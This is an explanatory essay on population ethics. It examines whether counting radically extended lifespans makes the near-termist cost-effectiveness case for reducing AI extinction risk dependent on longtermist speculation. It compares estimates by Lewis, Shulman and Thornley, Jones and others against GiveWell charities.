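# Does counting radically extended lifespans bring speculative future value into the near-termist case on AI risk?

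## What does it mean to count extended lifespans in the case for reducing AI risk?

The near-termist case for reducing AI risk counts only benefits to people alive today. It concerns a possible AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Proponents argue that preventing one deserves priority for the sake of the roughly 8 billion people who would die, whatever one thinks about future generations.

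The strength of the near-termist case depends partly on how many years people alive today have left to lose. At ordinary lifespans, the average is around 40. Some authors use a far larger number because they expect that AI, if it does not kill us, will bring radical life extension, which is medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing so that people live for centuries. The longevity assumption is that people alive today will get this medicine if we avoid an AI catastrophe. In the best-known model, this assumption makes the benefit of reducing AI risk 35 times as large. One objection is that an argument that relies on it is actually longtermist, even if it is presented as near-termist.

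### The moral views involved

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Suppose a donor can either pay for a clinic that will save a hundred people this year or slightly lower the chance of human extinction. A longtermist will ask how many future people would never live if humanity went extinct. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form of the view, on which what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the distant future. Thornley's *Summary* sets out their arithmetic. If there is at least a 0.1% probability that humanity survives for another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with at least ten billion lives per century, then the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, or 12,500 for every person now alive. Once they allow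 for space settlement or digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. On that figure, $100 spent on preventing pandemics yields about 200 million extra lives in expectation, compared with about 0.025 for the best available near-term spending.

These sums count a life that never begins as a loss. The total view supports this because it gives equal weight to the well-being of existing people and of people who would otherwise not exist. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, compare an imaginary world of 100 people at well-being level 10 with another of 200 people at level 5. Both contain 1,000 units of well-being, so on the total view they are equally good. The view also implies that having a child who lives happily makes the world better, other things equal, even if nobody else benefits. On this view, extinction is bad mostly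 because of the people who then never exist, since they greatly outnumber the people who die.

Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so creating happy people adds little or no value. Greaves's *Population axiology* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On such a view, curing a sick woman is good because she is better off, but a couple who decide against having a child deprive nobody. Extinction is still very bad because of the harm to those who die. As Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill note, people who hold standard person-affecting views still see some value in lowering extinction risk, because it lowers the risk of death for those alive today.

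Greaves classifies one group of person-affecting views by whose well-being they count. Presentists count only people who exist now. Actualists count everyone who ever actually exists, including future people. Necessitarians count those who will exist whichever option we choose. The near-termist case counts only people who exist now, as presentists do, but presentism is weak as a complete moral theory. Greaves imagines two possible futures with equal numbers of people, none yet born. In one they all live in bliss, and in the other they all live in hell. A presentist has to call the two equally good, and Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of the position.

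One can make the near-termist case without being a presentist, though. Someone may leave future people out of the calculation to see how much of the case remains, without believing that they don't matter. Bostrom (2026) takes this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He adopts the person-affecting perspective, which he describes as a focus on the interests of existing people, and leaves the impersonal perspective, which also includes possible future generations, for another occasion.

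The label "near-termist" can be misleading, because the argument restricts who benefits but not when. *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), gives "near-termist" and "person-affecting" as two names for the same present-focused argument. If a woman born in 1995 is still alive in 2700, her life in that year counts in full, while her great-grandchild's life in the same year counts for nothing. The longevity assumption can enter the near-termist case only because the argument doesn't limit when benefits occur.

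### The basic formula

The unit of account is the life-year, one year of life for one person. Let x be the probability of AI catastrophe, N the number of people alive, and R the average number of years they have left if there is no catastrophe. Take the simplest case, in which a catastrophe would come soon and kill everyone. People then have R years each with probability 1 − x and almost nothing otherwise, so the expected total is (1 − x) × N × R. Now suppose that some safety measure lowers the probability of catastrophe from x to x − d. The gain is the difference between the two totals:

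(1 − x + d) × N × R − (1 − x) × N × R = d × N × R

The life-years gained equal the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, times the number of people alive, times their average remaining years if no catastrophe occurs. The starting level of risk doesn't affect the gain, so lowering the risk from 50% to 49% gains as many life-years as lowering it from 2% to 1%.

The d in the formula is an absolute cut in risk, measured in percentage points. Estimates of what safety work achieves often give proportional cuts instead, and confusing the two can throw a result off by a factor of a hundred. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, for example, Lewis (2018) supposes that the risk of extinction from all causes this century is 1%, and that spending a billion dollars a year would lower it by 1% of itself, to 0.99%. In that case d is 0.0001, not 0.01. The formula gives the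 value of a cut once it is achieved. How much the risk falls for a given amount of money or work, known as its tractability, has to be estimated separately.

The simple case also somewhat overstates the total. If a catastrophe killed only half of humanity, preventing it would gain half as much. A commenter on the Forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* points out that over a century, new people gradually replace those alive now, while those who remain grow older. A catastrophe in 2090 would kill fewer of today's people and, at ordinary lifespans, take fewer years from each of them. Multiplying by the whole present population is therefore right for a catastrophe in the next few years but overstates the loss from a distant one.

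### Where 40 and 1,400 come from

Everything now depends on R. Two values for it recur in the debate. B is the average remaining years of life without radical life extension, and L is the average with it. The usual figures, 40 for B and 1,400 for L, come from Bostrom's 2026 paper, which uses them in a model of when to launch superintelligent AI.

For B, Bostrom subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from world life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and rounds the difference to 40 "for simplicity". The subtraction somewhat underestimates how many years a 30-year-old has left, because life expectancy at birth includes deaths in infancy and childhood. The choice of average matters more. Lewis subtracted the mean age, 38, from a life expectancy of 70.5 and got 32.5 years. The two estimates differ by less than a quarter, which is small compared with the gap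 between either of them and L.

The figure for L depends on the mortality hazard, the chance of dying in a given year. This hazard rises steeply with age, which is why so few people reach 100. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine holds everyone at the hazard of a healthy person in their early twenties in a developed country. He puts that at 0.05 to 0.08% a year, with most deaths due to accidents and other external causes, and uses 0.07%. If the hazard is constant, life expectancy is one divided by it. Similarly, if you roll a die until you get a six, which has a 1/6 chance on each roll, you will need six rolls on average. With a 0.0007 chance of death each year, people would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,430, which Bostrom rounds to 1,400.

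Few people would live close to the average lifespan in this kind of estimate. With a constant annual hazard of 1/1,400, the mean is 1,400 years, but about 7% of people die within the first century and half die within about 970 years. About 12% live past 3,000, which pulls the mean well above the median. The mean is also sensitive to small differences in the hazard. A hazard of 0.08% gives 1,250 years and 0.05% gives 2,000, though both rates are within Bostrom's range for healthy young adults.

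Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative estimate because superintelligent AI could also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people now. He leaves out more speculative possibilities, such as uploading minds to computers and keeping backup copies. The blog post *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) mentions another, that faster computation might speed up thought so that a person lives more than one subjective year per calendar year.

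Other assumptions behind the number are optimistic. It depends on everyone in the world, including the poorest and oldest people, having the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, and on that rate holding for longer than any state has lasted. It also requires medicine that makes old people young again, since slowing further decline would still leave an 80-year-old with an 80-year-old's risk of dying. Bostrom also runs a more modest case in which AI adds only 20 years, raising the average from 40 to 60, as might happen if medicine could not alter the underlying processes of ageing.

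### The 35-fold difference

Suppose 8 billion people are alive and a safety programme cuts the probability of AI catastrophe by one percentage point (d = 0.01). The gain is 0.01 × 8 billion × 40 = 3.2 billion life-years at B, and 0.01 × 8 billion × 1,400 = 112 billion life-years at L.

| Average remaining years without catastrophe | Life-years gained by a one-point cut | Multiple of the gain at B |
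|---|---|---|
| 40 (B) | 3.2 billion | 1 |
| 60 (20 extra years) | 4.8 billion | 1.5 |
| 1,400 (L) | 112 billion | 35 |

The factor of 35 is 1,400 divided by 40. It doesn't depend on the size of the population or of the cut, because both cancel. A one-point cut at L is therefore worth as much as a 35-point cut at B. Someone who accepts the longevity assumption can assume AI risk is up to 35 times less tractable and still get the same number of life-years per dollar.

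That factor relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every year of life is worth the same, so that a year in a person's thirteenth century adds as much as a year in her fifth decade. Bostrom thinks most people would instead value ten extra years more if they otherwise had 30 than if they otherwise had 1,390. The second is that radical life extension is certain to arrive if AI catastrophe is avoided. Let p be the probability that people now alive get it if there is no catastrophe. The average number of remaining years is then p × L + (1 − p) × B, which lies between 40 and 1,400, and the factor shrinks as p falls.

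### Two charges and a reply

Of the 112 billion life-years in the example, 108.8 billion exist only if the longevity assumption is true. The first objection is that this part of the sum rests on the same speculative premises as longtermism. The longevity assumption requires guesses about technologies nobody has built and benefits centuries away, and part of the near-termist case's appeal is that it seems to avoid such guesses. Bostrom (2003) had already raised a version of the idea that long lives could lead person-affecting views to longtermist conclusions. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that even views of this kind might lead to longtermism because of a small chance of anti-ageing medicine or uploading.

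The second charge is double counting. Long lives are a benefit of AI going well, so an advocate might count them once as a reward of developing advanced AI and again as a loss that safety work prevents. Adding both to one total would count the same years of life twice.

Defenders of the longevity assumption reply that the calculation counts only the life-years of people who are already alive, however far in the future those years fall. It gives no value to creating new people, so by this reasoning someone who rejects the total view can accept the whole calculation.

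## How strong is the case if people live normal lifespans?

If people live normal lifespans, spending on AI risk can still pass the tests that rich governments apply to safety measures. Whether it also beats the best global health charities depends on how tractable the risk is, and published guesses about that differ by a factor of several hundred.

### The cost of a life-year

When Lewis published his estimate in 2018, he knew of no earlier attempt to quantify the near-termist case. He multiplies 7.6 billion people by an average of 32.5 remaining years, so if everyone died tomorrow, 247 billion life-years would be lost. He spreads a 1% risk of extinction from all causes evenly over the century, which gives 0.01% a year. By his estimate, spending $1 billion in a given year lowers that year's risk by 1%, from 0.01% to 0.0099%. This one-in-a-million reduction saves an expected 247,000 life-years,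 at about $4,000 each.

Lewis reports a higher figure, a mean of $9,200 per life-year with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. His figure is higher because he gave his model ranges of possible values instead of single numbers, then averaged the cost per life-year across the results. That average is higher than the total cost divided by the average number of life-years gained. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to buy 100,000 life-years or 500,000. The cost per life-year is then either $10,000 or $2,000, with a mean of $6,000. But the expected gain is 300,000 life-years, or about $3,300 each. Lewis puts his own expected gain at around 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 each. A donor who wants to maximize expected life-years should use the $3,000 figure.

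Even so, it compares badly with the best charities. GiveWell looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for bednets. Most of the people saved are small children. Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) counts 58 more years of life for a child saved at age two, so these programmes cost roughly $60 to $95 per life-year. Lewis's figures are some 30 to 150 times higher.

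Lewis similarly thought it unlikely that reducing extinction risk was the best buy on a person-affecting view, but he called it a good buy because it compared well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. He also thought his estimates of the risk and the effect of spending were somewhat conservative. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, and the same money still removed a hundredth of it, a life-year would cost about $400.

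His other caveats matter less for the ranking. Choosing different probability distributions could change the mean by a factor of about two. Some philosophers deny that losing future years is what makes death bad. They would discount the benefit, but presumably they would discount the benefit of bednets too. Lewis also mentions that survivors might live extremely long and happy lives. He leaves this out of his calculation, although it could close much of the gap with the best charities.

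### Why another estimate came out 400 times cheaper

The 2022 Forum post on whether prioritising existential risks requires caring about future people gave a much more favourable figure. (Existential risks are risks of catastrophes, such as extinction, that would destroy humanity's long-term potential.) Its author compared several causes by the cost of saving one person now alive.

| Cause | Calculation | Cost per life saved |
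|---|---|---|
| Existential risks in general | $100 million to $1 billion for a cut of 0.01 percentage points | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $3 billion for a cut from 10% to 9.9% | $375 |
| Animal welfare | ten times as effective as bednets | $450 per human-life equivalent |
| Biological risk | $250 billion for a cut from 3% to 2.97%, then made about 100 times cheaper | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion for a cut from 40% to 39.6%, with 5 billion deaths | $1,250 |
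| Bednets | GiveWell's figure at the time | $4,500 |

The AI figure starts from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. The estimate was already several years old, and it was unclear how long the spending had to last or whether the 1% was a proportional cut or a full percentage point. The author assumed a proportional cut and 30 years of spending, which totals $3 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord puts AI risk at 10%, so the cut is 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million of 8 billion people in expectation, at $375 per life. If the 1% were a full percentage point, the cost would be $37.50 per life.

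Spread over 40 remaining years, the Forum post's $375 per life is about $9 per life-year. Lewis's inputs give a figure about 430 times as high. Population ethics explains none of this difference, because both calculations leave out people who don't yet exist. The Forum post assumes a risk ten times as high, and it prices cutting that risk by one-hundredth at $3 billion, while Lewis assumes $1 billion a year for a century, or $100 billion in total. Together, these two differences account for a factor of about 330. The Forum post's slightly larger population and slightly longer remaining lives account for the rest.

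Because the estimates were so rough, the author treated causes within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other as about equally cost-effective, and did not conclude that AI safety is clearly more cost-effective than bednets. On that reading, someone who strongly prioritizes AI risk over global health probably needs to care about future people.

Several readers thought even this was too generous to AI safety. The $375 depends on the 80,000 Hours figure, and some readers argued that the projects a donor could fund would reduce the risk by much less. The author tended to agree, and suspected that people who work on AI risk tend to overestimate what their work achieves.

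Another objection was that returns diminish as spending grows. One commenter thought the first $1 billion would be very cost-effective but expected total spending to reach tens of billions over the following decades, by which time an extra dollar might do 10 to 100 times less. That would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, and at most points in that range bednets save lives for less money. Another commenter thought it reasonable to assume logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of total spending buys the same cut in risk. A dollar added after $10 billion has been spent would then do a tenth as much as a dollar added after $1 billion.

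The $100 million to $1 billion in the table's first row has a different problem. It came from a discussion of how much funders should be willing to pay for a 0.01-point cut in existential risk. One commenter pointed out that willingness to pay a price does not show that anyone can provide the cut at that price. If GiveWell announced that it would fund any programme that saved a life for $500, that would not be evidence that such programmes exist. The person who had proposed the range replied that it reflected how much money longtermist funders had available, but that still does not make it an estimate of what the money achieves.

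The nuclear row also contains an error. The author meant to use the post's tractability estimate for biological risk, $250 billion for a 1% reduction, but the calculation uses $25 billion. With the larger sum, saving a life would cost $12,500.

### How population turnover shrinks the benefit

Lewis avoided the problem of population turnover by comparing a single year of spending with that year's risk. The Forum post has this problem because it applied a century of risk to the whole present population.

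A simple model gives the size of the error. Suppose everyone lives to exactly 80 and there are equal numbers of people at every age, so the average person has 40 years left. After 20 years, a quarter of today's people have died, and the rest have 30 years left on average. A catastrophe then would take 56% as many life-years from today's people as one now. The figure falls to 25% after 40 years and to zero after 80.

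If the risk is spread evenly over a century, a catastrophe would on average kill 40% of the people now alive and take 27% of the life-years they now have left. Correcting for the smaller number of deaths raises the Forum post's estimate from $375 per life to about $940. If returns are also ten times lower, the cost would be about $9,400, and bednets would be a cheaper way to save lives. The correction is much smaller for someone who expects the danger within the next ten years, because a catastrophe would on average still take about 88% of the life-years if the risk is spread evenly over that period.

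Timing therefore matters more to a near-termist than to a longtermist. Lewis notes that a view that counts only present people has a fairly short time horizon. If extinction risk is low now and will rise later, as he thought plausible, today's spending buys less than his even spread suggests. Necessitarian views are less sensitive to timing because they also count the deaths of people born before the catastrophe.

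Counting only those now alive weakens the case for animal welfare even more. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and reforms usually change how farmers house the next flock, so nearly all the animals who benefit are born after the donation. If we apply the rule to animals too, the $450 in the table gives little reason to prefer animal welfare to AI safety. If we count future chickens, we need a reason not to count future people. Another commenter added that human extinction would end factory farming, so a near-termist who gives weight to animal suffering might see much less value in preventing extinction.

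### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

GiveWell's figures have changed little since 2022, except that the cost of saving a life with bednets has risen by $1,000. The evidence on AI safety has not become much firmer. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), Michael Dickens said that there is none. He thinks nobody can estimate, with anything like GiveWell's rigour, how much a $10 million donation to a given organisation would reduce the risk of extinction. A very rough estimate is possible, but it would require making up some of the inputs, readers would disagree widely about them, and small changes to them would change the result greatly.

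Hazem, a first-year university student, estimated that one more AI safety researcher would do as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The estimate counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, so it does not belong to the near-termist case. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and keep everything else the same, the result drops to roughly $450,000 a year, which is still far more than most people could donate.

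But the estimate assumes that each doubling of research effort lowers AI risk by 5%, and Hazem found no empirical basis for this. A month after publication, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the estimate listed the group's probability of AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when its published figure was 25%. Hazem then warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and endorsed the calculation only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply.

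Hazem also adjusts the value of bednets for what AI might do. If a catastrophe comes two years after a donation, the child the donation saved gets two more years of life instead of 58. If AI goes well and ends extreme poverty within a few years, someone would probably have saved the child anyway. Together these possibilities lower the value of a GiveWell donation by about a quarter in the model. The first adjustment is fair, since a catastrophe would also cut short the lives that bednets save. The assumption that AI ends poverty is more doubtful, because it brings optimism about AI into a comparison that assumes normal lifespans.

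Commenters on Hazem's estimate raised a more basic worry, that safety work might make things worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, argued that the hard part is having a positive effect at all. Dickens believes that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain, and the cost per life saved is five times as high.

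How far diminishing returns have set in also depends on how much is already spent on AI safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) cites an estimate of just over $100 million worldwide in 2024. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) If that is about right, the extra $100 million a year in the 80,000 Hours estimate would have roughly doubled that spending. At that rate, spending is still a long way from the tens of billions that the Forum commenter expected, so the objection from diminishing returns is weaker for a donor today. However, low spending does not show that good projects lack funding.

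### The government cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the United States should spend more to protect its own citizens from catastrophes. They think a democratic government cannot base its policy on longtermism, because most voters would not accept the sacrifices it might require for tiny reductions in existential risk. They instead use the cost-benefit analysis that agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

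They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years, 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and add 5% for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Since the world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

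Shulman and Thornley propose spending less than $400 billion over ten years on a package of measures against all these risks, and suppose that it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, but they do not derive this figure from data.

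They price the benefit using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

With the lowest of these values, the calculation runs as follows:

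- A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, it saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if we count nobody else. The calculation uses ordinary life expectancy throughout. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the cost. With the central value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

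The case is weaker if the benefits are measured in quality-adjusted life-years, or years in full health, which health economists often value instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per year of health, Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1-point cut at $412 billion. If about 80% of that again goes to people already alive, their share is roughly $330 billion, less than the package's maximum cost of $400 billion. At that cost, the package would need to achieve more than the 0.1-point cut, which is the most cautious assumption about its effect.

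The programme is also aimed mostly at pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. They can defend the pandemic measures without forecasting anything unprecedented, because outbreaks about as bad as COVID-19 have come roughly once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. There is no such record for AI disasters, and they call their estimates for AI the most speculative of the three sets. Still, if each 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $517 billion, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself by lowering the risk by only about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000.

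### Does Jones's result depend on longer lives?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). He compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality of around 0.3%.

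In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. His baseline has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what is left of the removable part. He concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Because nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) notes in an article for Stanford's business school that even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

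Jones's baseline does not require radical life extension. It considers a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, and lowers the value of that person's life from $10 million to $7.5 million because ten of those years will have passed before the danger arrives. It gives no weight to future generations. Longer lives enter only at the top of the range in his simulations, where he allows a value of $15 million to reflect some of the benefits of AI. Using $15 million throughout would raise the baseline share from 15.8% to 20.2%, while $5 million would lower it to 8.3%.

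The shares are hard to reconcile with his inputs, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million per life that reduction is worth only $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures spending against ten years of income but the value of a life against one year's consumption. On the baseline inputs, even spending one year's GDP isn't worthwhile, because it costs $85,000 per person and removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth $25,000.

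The conclusion that society should spend much more could still be right, because Jones's baseline assumes a low risk and spending that does little to reduce it. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, spending the same year of GDP would reduce it by 1.25 percentage points, worth $125,000 per person. The baseline also assumes spending is far less effective than Shulman and Thornley estimate. In it, $400 billion reduces the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of their cautious figure. Neither figure is based on measurements of what safety spending has achieved.

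*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk were around 1%. This figure is the value of complete safety, not an estimate of how much safety a given budget can buy. The planner also pays forever, so the figure can't be used as a measure of the benefits to people alive today.

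### Why the best charities set a higher bar

A measure passes a rich country's cost-benefit test if it is worth more to the country's citizens than it costs them. Americans can afford to pay a lot for small reductions in their own risk of death, so a programme can pass even if it costs $10 million per life saved. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible has to compare the programme with the best other use of the money. In the discussion under Impatient_Longtermist's post, a commenter noted that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times cheaper. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, and replied that Jones was making a case to policymakers, not ranking causes.

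For AI risk, the two bars differ by less than a factor of 2,000, because a government that prevents a global catastrophe also saves people in other countries. There are about 24 people in the world for every American, so a programme that costs $10 million per American life saved costs around $400,000 per life saved worldwide, about 80 times GiveWell's figure.

We can compare the estimates by the cost each implies for lowering the risk by one percentage point. A one-point cut saves 80 million of the people now alive. Saving that many lives at GiveWell's $3,500 to $5,500 each would cost $280 billion to $440 billion, so AI safety work is more cost-effective only if it achieves the cut for less. The 80 million include 3.3 million Americans, whose lives are worth $23 trillion at $7 million each.

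| Estimate or threshold | Cost of a one-point cut |
|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | over $100 trillion |
| Most the US test allows, at $7 million per American life | $23 trillion |
| Lewis | $10 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious assumption | $4 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred assumption | $800 billion |
| Most that competes with GiveWell's charities | $280 billion to $440 billion |
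| Forum post of 2022, AI risk | $30 billion |

The comparison is approximate because it leaves out discounting and assumes that cutting risk by one percentage point costs a hundred times as much as cutting it by 0.01 points, although diminishing returns would make it more expensive than that. Shulman and Thornley also define a catastrophe as killing at least 5 billion people, not everyone, and their package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Even so, the estimates by Lewis and by Shulman and Thornley pass the American test but are less cost-effective than the best charities. Only the Forum post's estimate passes the test and beats the best charities, and it would fall behind those charities if returns were ten times lower and the risk were spread over a century.

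The charity bar applies to someone deciding where to give an extra dollar, and is less relevant to a government with hundreds of billions to spend. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million directed to charities in the year to January 2026, about a thousandth of the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. A government that spent $400 billion on malaria nets could not save lives at GiveWell's price of $5,500 each, because the nets could not absorb that much money at that price.

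## Does counting only people alive today keep out longtermism's assumptions?

The longevity assumption would close most of the gap between AI safety and the best charities. If people alive today had 1,400 years left instead of 40, Lewis's figure of about $4,000 per life-year would fall to about $115, a little above the $60 to $95 that GiveWell's programmes cost at ordinary lifespans. The calculation counts only people who are already alive, as its defenders say, but it may still depend on longtermist forecasts.

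Many people who reject longtermism doubt both that people who may never exist matter as much as people who do and that anyone can foresee the distant future well enough to plan for it. At ordinary lifespans, the near-termist case avoids both problems because it counts only people alive today, and nearly all their remaining years fall within the next century. At a life expectancy of 1,400 years, it still leaves out people who may never exist, but most of the benefit is now far away. With a constant mortality hazard, only about 97 of a person's 1,400 expected years would fall within the next century, and about half of the 1,400 would come after the year 3000. Someone who dismisses longtermism as guesswork about the far future but counts these years is relying on the same kind of guesswork, though about benefits to people alive today.

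Supporters of the near-termist case invite this objection when they call longtermism speculative. When Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one commenter complained that longtermists neglect people alive today because of "highly speculative considerations" about the next few million years. The year 3000 is less remote than that, but nobody alive has experience forecasting that far ahead.

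Whether a case that counts only people alive today is near-termist depends on how longtermism is defined. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) states its thesis in terms of how much far-future effects matter, without specifying whose lives they affect. Gustafsson and Kosonen define prudential longtermism, which holds for a person if our acts influence her expected well-being mainly through their effects in the far future. By that definition, anyone who expects to live 1,400 years could be a longtermist about herself. If longtermism has to include concern for people not yet born, the near-termist case stays near-termist at any lifespan. Asking which premises the near-termist and longtermist cases share is more useful than comparing definitions.

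### The premises of each case

Longtermists usually argue that people not yet born count, that the future may be long and good, that technology may transform human life, and that some present actions have lasting effects. They also need a premise about time, and Barrett and Schmidt hold in *Longtermist political philosophy* that well-being should count no less, or only slightly less, merely because it comes later.

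| Premise | Longtermist case | Near-termist case with 40 years left | Near-termist case with 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People not yet born count | Yes | No | No |
| The future is long and good | For up to a billion years | For decades | For centuries |
| Technology transforms life | Raises the stakes, but optional | Only in that AI becomes dangerous | Essential, and within decades |
| Present action has lasting effects | For as long as humanity could last | For decades | For centuries |
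| Later well-being counts in full | Essential | Matters little | Essential |

Counting only people alive today fully removes the premise about people not yet born. But the near-termist case with radical life extension assumes more about technology than longtermism does. Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion future people, at ten billion per century, could all live ordinary lives on Earth, so a longtermist doesn't need to assume any future technology. Without radical life extension, the near-termist loses the factor of 35. The near-termist also needs the technology soon. If it arrives in 2150, nearly everyone alive today will have died before they can benefit, while a longtermist loses little from the delay.

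Defenders can answer that anyone who worries about AI catastrophe already expects very powerful AI. A system able to kill everyone might also be able to cure ageing, so the premise that AI could cure ageing adds less than it seems to. But AI could have the first ability without the second. An engineered virus could kill billions of people even if neither humans nor AI had worked out how to rejuvenate old tissue.

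The figure of 1,400 years also assumes that civilization survives, since it allows only for individual accidents and illnesses. Suppose humanity gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI and then faces a 0.1% risk of destruction each year from other causes. Adding this to the individual risk cuts the average remaining life to about 580 years and the factor from 35 to about 15. With a 1% risk each year, the average is 93 years and the factor is 2.3. Longtermist estimates are far more sensitive to this risk. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, long enough for about 100 billion future people instead of 100 trillion.

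Those centuries also have to be good. One commenter on Bostrom's post objected that the model, which compares ordinary life, long life and death, omits the possibility that powerful people align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Such a regime could harm a person alive today for a few decades at ordinary lifespans, or for centuries if it also had rejuvenation medicine. A near-termist who assumes radically longer lives therefore has to ask, as longtermists do, whether the future will be worth living in.

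The longevity argument has a premise that is easy to miss, which is that safety work has lasting effects. Most of what we do today probably makes no predictable difference in 500 years. Longtermists often focus on extinction because it is permanent, and the longevity argument depends on the same fact. But it requires safety work to prevent a catastrophe, not just postpone it. If a measure only delays the catastrophe by ten years, each person gains at most ten years, whether she would have had 40 or 1,400 years left without it. In the near-termist's favour, nobody has to plan for the year 2500 now, because people who live to see rejuvenation medicine can deal with later dangers as they arise.

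Finally, the longevity assumption depends on giving later years full weight. Bostrom also runs his models with a pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. At his medium rate of 3% a year, and with constant hazards, an average of 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. The longevity assumption then multiplies the benefit by only about 1.8. A near-termist who thinks it reasonable to discount the far future at this rate can't also claim the factor of 35.

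### How long lives raise the stakes on a person-affecting view

Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" describes how much depends on these forecasts. Most of the essay concerns people who might one day exist. If ten billion people could live around each star in our supercluster of galaxies, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second we delay settling it. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a longtermist should care much more about whether we ever settle them than about when. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

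In section IV, Bostrom asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. His answer depends on whether people now alive might survive to enjoy advanced technology. If the chance is negligible, extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss Bostrom places in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk is then very important but doesn't dominate all other causes, and a donor has to compare them in detail.

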